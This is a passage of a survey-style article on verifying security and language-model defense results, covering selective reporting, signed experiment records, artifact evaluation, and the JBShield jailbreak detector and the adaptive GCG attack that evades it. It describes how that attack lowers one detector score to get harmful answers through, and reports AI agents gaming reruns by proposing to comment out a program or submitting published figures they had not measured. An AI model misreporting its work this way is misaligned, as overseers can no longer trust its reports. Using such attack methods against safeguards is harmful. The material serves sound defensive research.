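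Papers that introduce agent benchmarks often omit details needed to check their results. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored eight such papers and four that introduced older, simpler tests. They checked whether each paper disclosed the benchmark's version, the software around the model, the sampling settings, resource use, and a breakdown of failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers reported how much time, money or how many tokens its test runs used, so a reader can't tell a single attempt from the best of a thousand. None fully identified the software environment either, so someone who rebuilds it may get a different version.

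Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. Their evidence about defense claims is indirect because the papers they scored introduced benchmarks, not defenses, and one person did all the scoring. They also scored what the papers disclosed about their settings, so a paper could score well without releasing any responses.

Two larger reviews found similar problems. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences and could not determine the exact model version in 73.6% of them. Their experiments showed that a model's resistance to jailbreaks can change with its version and the precision of its weights. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular training and evaluation programs, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. Most dropped these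 runs without showing a count, and about a fifth included them in the score, which can make a defense look stronger.

### Publishing the best of several runs

A release can contain everything in the table for one run and still mislead readers if the team made several runs and released only the most favorable one.

Suppose a team tests a defense on 100 requests with one try each, and every try has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance *q* that a single run gives an ASR of 5% or less is about 5.8%. The chance that at least one of *k* runs comes out that low is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

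| Number of runs | Lowest ASR, on average | Chance that at least one run gives 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 6% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 26% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 45% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 69% |

A team that makes ten runs and publishes the lowest will therefore, on average, report little more than half the true rate of 10%. The average of all ten runs would fall within about two percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time. The published run's log is genuine, and a recount or a perfect judge would confirm its figure. The team may not intend to deceive anyone, because it may keep adjusting its code until a run looks right and think of the earlier runs as debugging.

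Real runs may vary less than this. If the same ten requests succeed every time and the other ninety always fail, every run gives the same result and a team has no better one to select. Results may also vary more, because a team can choose among prompt templates, judges and test sets as well as runs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the same compressed model on three machine configurations and found toxic answers in 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of cases, with the lowest figure almost 30% below the highest. They attribute the differences to random sampling.

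Preregistration is the usual remedy. Before testing, the team publishes a dated plan that fixes the requests, the attacks, the judge, the number of runs and how failed runs will be treated, so readers can compare the results with it. Zhang and colleagues registered predictions for their guardrail study, so readers know that one of them failed. But a team can still make private trial runs before registering, and a plan doesn't show that the published numbers came from the planned runs.

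### Signing the record during the run

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want a record that ties the published numbers to a particular run and that the author can't later alter or disown. They built a tool for this, K-Veritas, which works as follows:

1. The author puts "kveritas run" in front of the command that starts the experiment. An observer program on the author's computer then watches the experiment without changing it.
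2. The observer captures everything the experiment prints, picks out the reported metrics, and measures the use of processors, memory and disk every second.
3. It hashes the source files before and after the run. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible.
4. At the end, the observer computes one hash over the whole session: the code, printed output, metrics, hardware readings and software environment.
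5. It sends only this hash to an outside service, which signs it with a secret key that the author never holds.
6. The author publishes the signed report and the source code. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key, and any later edit to the record makes the check fail.

Keita and Homan would accept any other tool that has six properties. The observer must not change the experiment or read its dataset. The record must link the metrics to a specific execution whose hardware activity fits the claimed work. Any edit must be detectable, someone other than the author must hold the signing key, and outsiders must be able to verify the record without trusting the author.

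A hash can also cover files that the author withholds. A team that considers some harmful responses too dangerous to publish could include their hashes in the signed record and later show the files to a few reviewers, who could confirm that nobody had changed them.

K-Veritas makes selective reporting harder. The service registers every run under the observer when it ends, including crashed and interrupted ones, and the report lists how many runs were registered and how many the author kept. The service cannot detect runs that the author never placed under the observer.

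Other frauds remain possible. An author can write a script that does a lot of computing and then prints invented numbers. Someone who controls the computer's operating system or firmware can feed the observer false readings, and anyone who steals the service's key can sign whatever they like. Keita and Homan acknowledge this, but argue that fabrication would at least require more than it does now, when a text editor is enough.

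That argument is weaker for many defense claims. An evaluation that queries a commercial model over the internet does little computing on the author's machine, so a script that fabricates the responses would look much like one that receives them. K-Veritas marked one 1.8-second run in its own registry as having too little hardware data to judge. Because the service receives only a hash, its signature shows that the record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the record was true then.

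Keita and Homan are also promoting their own tool, K-Veritas, which they call the "official" implementation of a requirement they proposed. Its registry held only 43 records in October 2026. However, they say that other tools would be equally valid and that an independent nonprofit should maintain the standard.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A trusted execution environment makes it harder for a machine's owner to cheat, because it is an isolated area of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the program loaded there and signs a statement linking the program to its inputs and outputs. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an auditor loads the test and a company loads its encrypted model, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of signed evaluation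 to graphics processors, which makes it much more practical for language models.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) designed a signed statement that accompanies a deployed agent's answer and shows that a named open-source guardrail ran. They warn against advertising this as proof of safety. In their test, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer could also study the guardrail's public code and jailbreak it.

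Someone with physical access to the machine can defeat these protections. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract an Intel signing key and forge statements that passed verification. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for these protections, but a company that tests a defense on its own servers has physical access to them. A signed result from a cloud provider's data center is stronger evidence if the outsider trusts the provider and can verify where the machine was.

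With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can publish a hash of its secret weights and then prove mathematically, without a trusted chip, that a model with those weights produced a given response. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the method to evaluation results, but a language model needs a separate proof for each token (a word or part of a word). Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, timed a newer proof system on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and then made the system up to 6.84 times faster. Even with that speedup, proving a response would take more than 200 times as long as generating it.

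| Method | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware, no graphics processor (Schnabl) | Compressed Llama 3.1 8B | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor |
| Secure hardware with a graphics processor (Chantasantitam) | Three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1% to 11% more time than on the same secure hardware without the signed record |
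| Signed guardrail (Jin) | A chat agent | 25% to 38% more time, and $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104 |
| Zero-knowledge proof (South) | A model with 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof (timed by Sanjaya) | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 147.7 seconds, against 0.09 seconds to produce the answer |

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates zero-knowledge proofs as needing more research and development before companies can use them with frontier models. Secure hardware with graphics processors already has low enough overhead for ordinary evaluations.

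If the model's weights are public, outsiders can check a log without special hardware. Regenerated responses may differ from an honest log because tiny rounding differences can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to pick the most likely token every time. In the paper's method, the checker feeds the prompt and the logged response into a trusted copy of the model and compares each logged token with the one the copy would have picked using the response's original random seed. In honest logs, over 98% of tokens match, and the method reliably detects a model with heavily compressed weights within 300 tokens.

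Karvonen and colleagues tested altered models and wrong settings but did not test doctored logs. A response that someone had rewritten by hand should stand out in the same way. A team could still try many seeds and publish the most favorable results, so it should commit to its seeds in advance.

A signed log proves at most what a team ran, not whether the test was a good one, and it may not cover the scoring. The leaderboard in *Training Witnesses* (2026), for example, can attest an evaluation's inputs and outputs but does not verify the scoring. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The flawed WildGuard test, in which the guardrail read each request without its disguise, would still have produced valid signatures if it had run in secure hardware.

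## Rerunning the authors' code: how artifact evaluation works and what it has found

A signed log protects the record of one run, but someone has to run the released code again to learn whether the experiment gives the same figures. Academic computer security has an organized process for this, called artifact evaluation. Volunteer committees at the leading conferences examine the artifacts behind accepted papers (code, data, models and other materials) and award badges that authors can print on their papers.

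The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose badges several of these conferences have used, distinguishes reproduction from replication. In a reproduction, another team obtains the result with the authors' artifacts, so a rerun is a reproduction. In a replication, another team obtains the result with materials it made itself, for example by reimplementing the defense from the paper's description. The ACM used the two terms the other way round until 2020, so readers can misinterpret older badges.

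### From submission to badge

In 2025, USENIX Security, one of the four top security conferences, began requiring authors to share their artifacts or explain why they couldn't. The stricter 2026 rules require authors to provide the artifacts when they first submit the paper. After conditional acceptance, the committee checks that everything the paper promised is public, matches the original submission, and covers the paper's main contributions. A paper that fails this check loses its acceptance. Authors can request an exception for reasons such as licensing or ethics, but the reviewers may refuse it.

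Checking that the code works is a separate step, and it is still optional. In the first cycle of 2026, authors could apply until January 29 and exchange messages with the evaluators from February 6 to March 4. Decisions followed on March 11. At least two evaluators examine each artifact. They know who the authors are but stay anonymous themselves, and the authors may repair the artifact during the evaluation.

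The evaluators work from an artifact appendix, which the authors write. USENIX's *Submission instructions* recommend keeping it to at most three pages. The appendix lists the required hardware and software, the paper's major claims, and the experiments that support each claim, with estimates of the human and computing time. For a defense paper, it might list the claim that the defense cuts the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, followed by the commands that run the attack with and without the defense. Evaluators also read the paper, but they get no instructions for testing a claim that the authors leave out of the appendix.

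Authors choose which of the optional badges to apply for. USENIX's *Badges* defines all three:

| Badge | What the committee has confirmed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The files are public, in a permanent archive | Whether they run, and whether they are correct or documented |
| Functional | The artifact is documented, has all its key components, and runs | Whether its output agrees with the paper |
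| Reproduced | Evaluators used the artifact to get results that support the main claims, "within an allowed tolerance" | Whether the experiment was a good test of the claim |

The definition doesn't fix the tolerance, so the evaluators have to judge how close is close enough.

Most evaluators are early in their careers. For the 2023 conference, USENIX (2023) assembled a committee of 127, mainly PhD students, postdocs and early-career researchers who had nominated themselves. Each member judged one or two artifacts per cycle of four to five weeks. The committee wrote close to 350 reviews and more than 2,750 comments, and 140 artifacts earned at least one badge.

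Other conferences differ in the details. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process* for 2026 begins with a "kick-the-tires" period, in which evaluators only check that they can open the artifact and run a minimal example. The proposed experiments should take no more than a day to run. If the original experiments took longer, the authors design smaller ones and explain why these still support the paper. NDSS, another of the top four, also accepts scaled-down experiments for its "reproduced" badge. ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts* encourages authors to take part but doesn't require it, and the conference's committee will evaluate artifacts that never become public.

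### What the badge counts reflect

Almost everyone who applies for a "reproduced" badge gets one. According to secartifacts' *Results*, the NDSS committee evaluated 63 artifacts in 2025 and awarded the badge to 45, or 90% of the roughly 50 whose authors had asked for it. One of the 45 was IsolateGPT, a design for isolating the parts of a language-model system from one another. Authors decide whether to apply, write the instructions and can fix problems during evaluation, so the high pass rate is unsurprising and doesn't show what share of security papers have results that hold up.

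The effect of self-selection became visible at USENIX Security once sharing was mandatory. The statistics page *USENIX Security* gives these counts:

| Year | Artifacts | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 107 | 98 | 65 | 57% |
| 2023 | 140 | 138 | 119 | 96 | 69% |
| 2024 | 142 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| 2025 | 394 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |

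The number of artifacts nearly tripled in 2025, but the number of reproduced results rose by only 50%. Many authors did only what the rule required. For 190 of the 394 artifacts, no committee had confirmed that the code runs.

It is also unclear how much such rules increase sharing overall. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, built a program to find artifact links and ran it on nearly 9,000 papers from the four top conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily, but policy changes did not consistently bring an increase, though they did coincide with a move to more stable hosting.

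### What happened when outsiders ran the code

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues ran the largest test of machine-learning artifacts in security, reported in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023). They collected 744 papers that used machine learning, published at the four top conferences between 2013 and 2022, and found code for 298 of them, or 40%. They then tried to run all 298, allowing up to an hour for setup and debugging if the code did not work at once, and up to ten hours for training if a model needed it. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The project took more than eight person-years.

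Later papers disagree about how much of the code ran. The follow-up by members of the same team gives 44%, while other researchers quote 46%, and the original text contains both 44% and 42%. The counts behind the original chart explain most of this:

| Conference | Artifacts | Did not run | Ran, same results | Ran, different results | Ran, but with parameters, files or output missing | Sum of outcomes |
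|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P | 61 | 30 | 11 | 1 | 20 | 62 |
| USENIX Security | 92 | 53 | 21 | 3 | 16 | 93 |
| CCS | 96 | 53 | 19 | 3 | 22 | 97 |
| NDSS | 49 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 50 |
| All four | 298 | 166 | 59 | 11 | 66 | 302 |

The outcomes for each conference add up to one more than its number of artifacts. Subtracting the 166 failures from 298 leaves 132 artifacts that ran (44%), while adding up the three kinds of artifact that ran gives 136 (46%). The 42% figure appears to be a mistake, because the text puts 22% of artifacts in the two groups that ran without giving the same results, but the group with something missing alone accounts for 22%. A fair estimate is that about 45% of the artifacts ran and about 20% gave the published results.

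Neither figure is an estimate of how many papers were wrong, because only 11 artifacts ran and gave different results. Far more often, the code needed a software package that no longer existed, called a file that the authors had not uploaded, or came without usable instructions. One artifact had more than 70 files and no directions, and its main file was commented out, so it did nothing. Another paper claimed a performance gain, but its code printed only "DONE!". Someone with a month and the authors' help would have gotten some of these artifacts to run, but an outsider usually could not do so in an afternoon.

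*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, the team's 2025 follow-up by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, looked at four smaller conferences. It covered 2,009 papers on all security topics from 2013 to 2023 and found 579 artifacts. The team got 35% of the artifacts to run, again with an hour for debugging. Only 78 papers, or 3.9% of the total, had code that both ran and was designed to produce the paper's results.

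Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, reran artifacts much closer to the subject of language models, although they are not defenses. They come from papers on systems in which language models confirm known software vulnerabilities by exploiting them. Chen could access artifacts for 59 of 104 such papers and ran a sample of 18. Ten completed their workflow unaided, and an eleventh did so after he installed missing software. Most of the other seven lacked a usable list of required software, or depended on outside services or datasets.

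Chen then examined 102 test cases from one of the artifacts in the larger collection, each supposed to trigger a particular vulnerability. In 58 of them, the vulnerability named in the script differed from the one named on the folder. He also took 30 cases that had reported success and reran them against software in which the vulnerability had been repaired. Twenty reported success again. Those scripts ran without trouble, but their success messages did not show that they had exploited the intended vulnerability.

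### How long a badge stays true

Committees seem to help, but the evidence is limited. In the 2023 study, the share of papers with code did not rise significantly after 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its committee (p = 0.068). The test was insensitive because it pooled all four conferences, and the other three had no committee during the period.

The 2025 follow-up made a better comparison, between two conferences that both started artifact evaluation in 2017. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than unevaluated ones (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, a wireless security conference, the interval was −18 to 27 points, so there may have been no difference. ACSAC's evaluators and authors spend a month discussing the artifact, while WiSec's authors only submitted theirs and received a decision. Olszewski and colleagues think the exchange may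 explain the gap, which is plausible, but careful authors may also be more willing to submit their artifacts for evaluation.

A badge records what worked when the committee tested the artifact. For the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues followed the authors' instructions for 19 badged artifacts from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges for 15. Most of the disagreements came from software that had changed or data that only the committee could open. Their follow-up included 22 artifacts with "reproduced" badges from ACSAC and WiSec, and about two-thirds still ran. One paper had all three badges, but the files online produced only supplementary figures, not the main results. Badges could also understate what an artifact supported, as with one that had only a "functional" badge but let them reproduce all of the paper's claims.

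In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) studied 97 artifacts from ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS, all of which had passed the most demanding check. Some were from 2020 and some from a recent year. The team tried to get each one running within about an hour, using web searches and AI tools but without contacting the authors. Twelve were missing or incomplete, and another 23 needed hardware or software the team did not consider widely available. The team got 43 of the remaining 62 running. Ballon (2026) adds in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an article from the researchers' institute, that only 23 took less than ten minutes of active effort, and that three artifacts had stopped working within four months of their evaluation.

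The figure of 43 out of 97 overstates the decay, because the 23 artifacts with special requirements might run on the right machine. Of the artifacts the team could try, 69% worked. Even so, anyone relying on a two-year-old badge should expect to do some repairs.

Some of the losses are easy to prevent. neuromancer.sk's *The goals of artifact evaluation*, an essay by someone who has served on these committees since 2021, found that 34 of 288 artifact links from ACSAC between 2017 and 2025 were broken, 16 of them from 2024 alone. ACSAC had accepted links to personal websites and to a service that hosts files only during anonymous review. USENIX Security had two broken links out of 828. It no longer accepts even GitHub, where owners can delete or change their files at any time.

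### Letting language models do the reruns

Much of the work in rerunning code is installing packages, reading error messages and trying again. Language models can do this, and several teams have tested how well they do it.

*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) tested a toolkit on the artifacts from the 2023 study. The first stage uses a small model to predict from the paper and its instructions whether the code will run. In the second stage, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, tries to install and run the code in an isolated environment. The paper reports that the two stages together classified 72% of 126 artifacts correctly.

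A program that always answered "does not run" would have scored slightly higher than that figure, because 74% of those artifacts did not run without extra work, by the human verdicts. The toolkit found nine of the 33 that did run. Its first stage discarded only six of 130 papers, three of them wrongly. The agent was more useful on its own, since it set up 23 of 82 runnable artifacts without human help. But it also reported success on 46 that had not run out of the box for the human team. It may have repaired some of these, or it may have been mistaken. In one trial during development, the agent proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would finish without an error.

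Newer models do far better. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, published in November, drew a random sample of papers with code from those that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected as spotlights. They kept 36 papers and listed 1,463 individual results from the main tables. Five people then tried to reproduce each result independently, on separate servers and with coding agents to help them:

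| Outcome of the human reruns | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the published figure | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Ran, but disagreed with the published figure | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing files, software problems or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Blocked by computing needs or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

Wang and colleagues had four AI models, working alone, try to reproduce the 1,029 confirmed results, with up to 24 hours per paper and eight high-end graphics processors. With only the paper and the released code, the models reproduced 76.4% on average, from 67.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 89.2% for Opus 5. Another agent had prepared an improved version of each artifact, with repaired code, an installation procedure, scripts that start each experiment, and a guide explaining the choices. With these versions, the average rose to 92.6%, and every model reproduced more than 90%.

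These rates can't be compared with the 2023 study's 20% to measure progress. The papers are newer and come from another field, the time limit is 24 hours instead of one, and people had already shown that all 1,029 results were reproducible. The experiment does show that much of the difficulty came from details the authors had left out, since writing them down helped even the strongest model.

It also shows that an automated rerun can find faults in released code. One paper's code silently gave the same label to all 10,000 images in a validation set. An agent using that code got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898, compared with 2.303 in the paper. After the preparing agent sorted the images correctly, the loss was 2.288, so the paper's figure was sound. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar tool for software-engineering papers that has also exposed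 mismatches between papers and their artifacts.

The cost is modest. Model fees for the raw code ranged from $11 to $97 per paper, and preparing an improved artifact cost about $140. Neither figure includes the cost of graphics processors.

Automated reruns need checking, however. The agents could see the published figures and sometimes submitted a matching number they had not properly measured. One agent measured a running time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a projection to the full dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore had a second AI system audit the execution records. In one round of tests, it rejected 173 of the 869 matching results that Gemini 3.8 Flash had obtained from raw code. A different auditor rejected 119 of the same results. Two people then checked 818 outcomes by hand and found that 39 were invalid. The first auditor had missed eight of these, and the second had missed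 15.

An agent rerunning a defense paper would be in the same position. It would have access to the expected attack success rate of 2%, and an attack can fail by accident in many ways. Its transcripts would need to be read in the same way as the logs of the original evaluation.

### Why language-model results are especially hard to rerun

Most papers in the 2023 study used models that their authors had trained and could have released, but evaluations of language-model defenses often depend on a model that someone else owns. When a company withdraws a version of a commercial model, code that calls it stops working, and a newer version may refuse different requests, so the stored responses are the only evidence left to examine. Evaluations of open models can have the same problem if a commercial model served as the judge. Wang and colleagues dropped four of their 50 sampled papers because they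 could not access closed models.

Random sampling is a subtler obstacle because it makes the "allowed tolerance" hard to choose. In the earlier example, the defended model had nine successful attacks in 450 responses, or 2%. If a rerun must come within 5% of that figure, it can differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than one response, so it must give exactly nine successes again. If each response independently has a 2% chance of being a success, this happens only about 13% of the time, so an honest result would usually fail.

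Suppose the authors had reported the same result as a block rate of 98%. Five percent of 98% is 4.9 points, so any rerun above 93.1% passes. A rerun with 31 successful attacks, more than three times as many as before, would count as a reproduction.

The tolerance should instead be based on how much results vary between honest runs. Wang and colleagues used their five human runs to calculate, for each result, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. Even among the results that people had confirmed, 32% differed between runs by more than a tenth of the published value.

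A reader who has only the original run can still estimate the range of results to expect from a rerun. When two runs of equal size have the same true success rate, each success is equally likely to have come from either run. Given nine successes in the first 450 responses, a second run should have between 2 and 20, an ASR of 0.4% to 4.4%. A rerun of this size would reveal a defense that actually lets through 10% of attacks, but it couldn't distinguish 2% from 3%. This again assumes independent responses, so real reruns may agree more closely.

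Attacks that need as much compute as GCG are hard to run in a one-day evaluation, so authors may offer a scaled-down version. With 50 requests and one response to each, a defense with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 2% shows no successful attacks 36% of the time, and one with a true ASR of 5% shows none 8% of the time. Evaluators who see no successes can conclude that the code runs and the defense isn't failing badly, but they can't confirm that the ASR is 2%.

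### Confirming numbers or making code reusable

People who run artifact evaluations disagree about what the evaluations are for. The essay on neuromancer.sk argues that comparing an artifact's output with the numbers in the paper adds relatively little, because evaluators are very unlikely to spot a bug that invalidates the findings in the time available, and even less likely to catch authors who fake their results. Authors who polish an appendix to earn the "reproduced" badge also have less time to make their code readable. The essay's author has seen committees approve code because it passed every check in the appendix, even though it would be miserable to build on.

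CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, dropped its "reproduced" badge in 2025. It did not publish its reasons, but one may have been the need for expensive or custom equipment. In its guidelines, CHES asks authors to imagine a new graduate student in 2030 whose supervisor wants the artifact changed to do something else.

In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) also find that evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but has not yet led researchers to build on each other's work. They propose running artifacts on shared public infrastructure and having other researchers maintain and extend them after publication, while the archive keeps the original version.

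Olszewski and colleagues put more weight on the numbers, recommending that authors provide code for every claim in a paper and that the code print the paper's tables and figures directly. They accept that a rerun does not detect errors in the computation itself, but their surveys give a reason to check the output anyway. In the 2023 study, the output of 57% of the artifacts did not correspond to the claims in the paper, so outsiders had nothing to compare with those claims.

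For defense claims, reusable code is more useful than a confirmed number. Outsiders who want to attack a defense have to load it, feed it new inputs and often look inside it while it runs. This is slow with code that can only repeat one table. The argument against reproduction badges is also strongest when the artifact stays private. In 2025, NDSS gave "reproduced" badges to two artifacts that did not have the "available" badge. Readers of those papers can see that the committee reported getting the claimed results, but they did not get any code to attack through the evaluation.

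Still, an attacker needs to reproduce the published 2% under the original attack before trying a new one. Otherwise, the defense's authors can reply that the attacker set it up wrongly, an objection that matching their number largely answers.

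## What a successful rerun cannot detect: JBShield, Sabre and fine-tuning safeguards

JBShield, the defense behind the claim "from 61% to 2%", has every badge that USENIX Security awards. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues who studied WildGuard) presented it there in August 2025. In May 2026, two other researchers published an attack that got harmful answers past its detector about half the time. Nothing suggests that the evaluators who awarded the badges made a mistake. They confirmed what the authors had asked them to confirm, which did not include resistance to this kind of attack.

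### How JBShield detects a jailbreak

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. The list for the last token reflects the prompt as a whole. Zhang and colleagues treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to concepts.

To find a "toxic" direction, Zhang and colleagues pair 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones, subtract the model's internal activations for one prompt in each pair from those for the other, and take the main direction of the differences. They find a "jailbreak" direction the same way, using 30 jailbreak prompts and 30 plain harmful ones. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction corresponded to words such as "caution" and "warning", and the jailbreak direction for several attacks corresponded to words such as "sure". They conclude that a jailbroken model still detects that a request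 is harmful, but that the jailbreak adds a push toward compliance that overrides the warning.

For each new prompt, the detector calculates two scores:

toxic score = cos(prompt − average harmless prompt, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(prompt − average harmful prompt, jailbreak direction)

The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. JBShield flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores reach their thresholds. A second component then changes the model's internal state as it answers, adding some of the toxic direction and subtracting some of the jailbreak direction, to make its response safe.

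### What the evaluators ran

The main experiment used nine attacks on five open models, usually with 50 prompts per attack. The 45 results in the paper's table average to an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.6% for the defended models, which rounds to 3% rather than 2%.

*USENIX Security '25 Artifact Appendix* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) lists three major claims: that the directions correspond to meaningful words, that the detector is 95% accurate on average, and that the full defense cuts the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Each claim has its own script, and the scripts take about one, four and two hours to run, respectively. An evaluator needs at least two graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

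The artifact includes the attack prompts. For five of the nine attacks, the team had generated new prompts by running a standard attack program against the defended model, so these attacks had some chance to adjust to the defense. But the programs used their usual objectives, which did not include lowering JBShield's scores. The evaluators' script reuses the stored prompts, so it doesn't run the attack programs again.

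The paper does report an adaptive attack. The team modified three attack programs to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, and generated 50 prompts per model with each. All three scored 0% on Llama-3-8B, and the highest result on any model was 18%. (The text gives an average of 0.4% for the program that reached 18%, but the table's figures average 3.6%.) The appendix's claims and scripts do not include this experiment, so the "reproduced" badge does not cover it.

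### An attack on one of the two conditions

Because JBShield requires both scores to be high, an attacker needs to lower only one. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, assumed a white-box attacker who also knows the detector's directions and thresholds. They started from GCG, the program that searches for a string to add to a harmful request. In their experiments, standard GCG did not get past JBShield, which supports the original result. They then gave the search different goals, using 100 harmful requests for each:

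| What the search tried to do | Requests for which it produced a string | Successful attacks | Published ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the model's refusal | 98 | 6 | 6.1% |
| Lower the jailbreak score | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Lower the toxic score | 94 | 47 | 50.0% |
| Suppress refusal and lower the toxic score | 88 | 47 | 53.4% |

An attack counted as successful if the detector missed it and a judge rated the answer unsafe. Derya and Sunar calculate the success rate per string produced, not per request. They argue that an attacker has to combine both goals, but per 100 requests, the combined attack did no better against the detector than lowering the toxic score alone.

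Across five settings, the combined attack had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 46.2% by the published count, or about 43 successes per 100 requests. In one setting, the attack reached 48.4% on JBShield's own test requests, so an easier set of requests doesn't explain the result. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind did not stop the attack either, and its ASR ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

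Against the full defense, the attack reached 30.7% with the original calibration size and 38.0% after one recalibration. Derya and Sunar say the two corrections to the model's internal state have separate triggers. The jailbreak score stayed high throughout, so the correction it triggers still ran and presumably stopped some of the attacks. But Zhang and colleagues write that the second component, which makes both corrections, acts only when the detector flags a jailbreak. If the code worked that way, the component would have done nothing for prompts that evaded the detector, and the full defense would have been as weak as the detector.

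Chance is not a plausible explanation for the original team's adaptive attack scoring 0% on the same model. If an attack fails in all 50 tries, its true success rate is below about 6% at 95% confidence. The design of the attack matters more. When Derya and Sunar tried to lower both scores with equal weight, the ASR was 14.2%, compared with 50.0% for lowering the toxic score alone, because changes that lowered one score tended to raise the other. A sensible-looking adaptive attack can therefore be several times weaker than a similar one. Nobody outside the original team can tell why its attack failed because, according to Derya and Sunar, the original paper doesn't describe the modified goal in detail and no code for it was public when they wrote.

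Their own result needs checking too. They tested only one model and have promised to release their code after peer review. A sign in the printed formulas also conflicts with their definition of the refusal direction, so the search as printed would make refusals more likely. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the measured results show the opposite, but only the code can confirm that. Checking a break takes less work than checking a defense, because it is enough for someone else to try a handful of the attack strings and find that they work.

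### The replacement is in the same position

Derya and Sunar also propose a new defense, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's internal state that largely controls whether it refuses. RTV measures how closely the internal state aligns with that direction at three layers and for the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then calculates how unusual those numbers are:

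*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *f* is the list of 15 numbers, *μ* is the average list for a group of ordinary prompts, and Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The result, the Mahalanobis distance, is similar to a count of standard deviations from the average. RTV calculates a prompt's distance from harmless prompts and from plain harmful ones, which the model can usually refuse by itself, and flags the prompt if it is far from both groups.

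RTV flagged all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

These results are encouraging, but JBShield once had similar evidence in its favor, a low success rate for an adaptive attack that its own authors had designed. Derya and Sunar tried five settings for how strongly the search should favor evading RTV. The lowest worked best, and they did not report trying anything lower. Most searches used nearly all of their 600 steps, while the successful ones usually finished early. Derya and Sunar take this as a sign that the remaining requests are inherently hard to attack, though those requests might be easier to attack with a better search.

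An attacker might not need to adapt. RTV detected only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, which rewords requests in natural language, while JBShield detected 77%. Derya and Sunar did not measure how many of the missed prompts got harmful answers, so the 42% that RTV missed is not an attack success rate.

### Sabre and the useless gradient

JBShield's code worked as described, but the evaluation code for Sabre, a defense for image classifiers, was faulty. Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. It is designed to remove adversarial changes from an image before a classifier labels it. These changes, often too small for a person to notice, cause the classifier to give the wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

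The usual way to find such alterations is to compute a gradient, which indicates how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attack makes a small change that should increase the error, computes the gradient again, and repeats:

new image = image + step size × sign of the gradient

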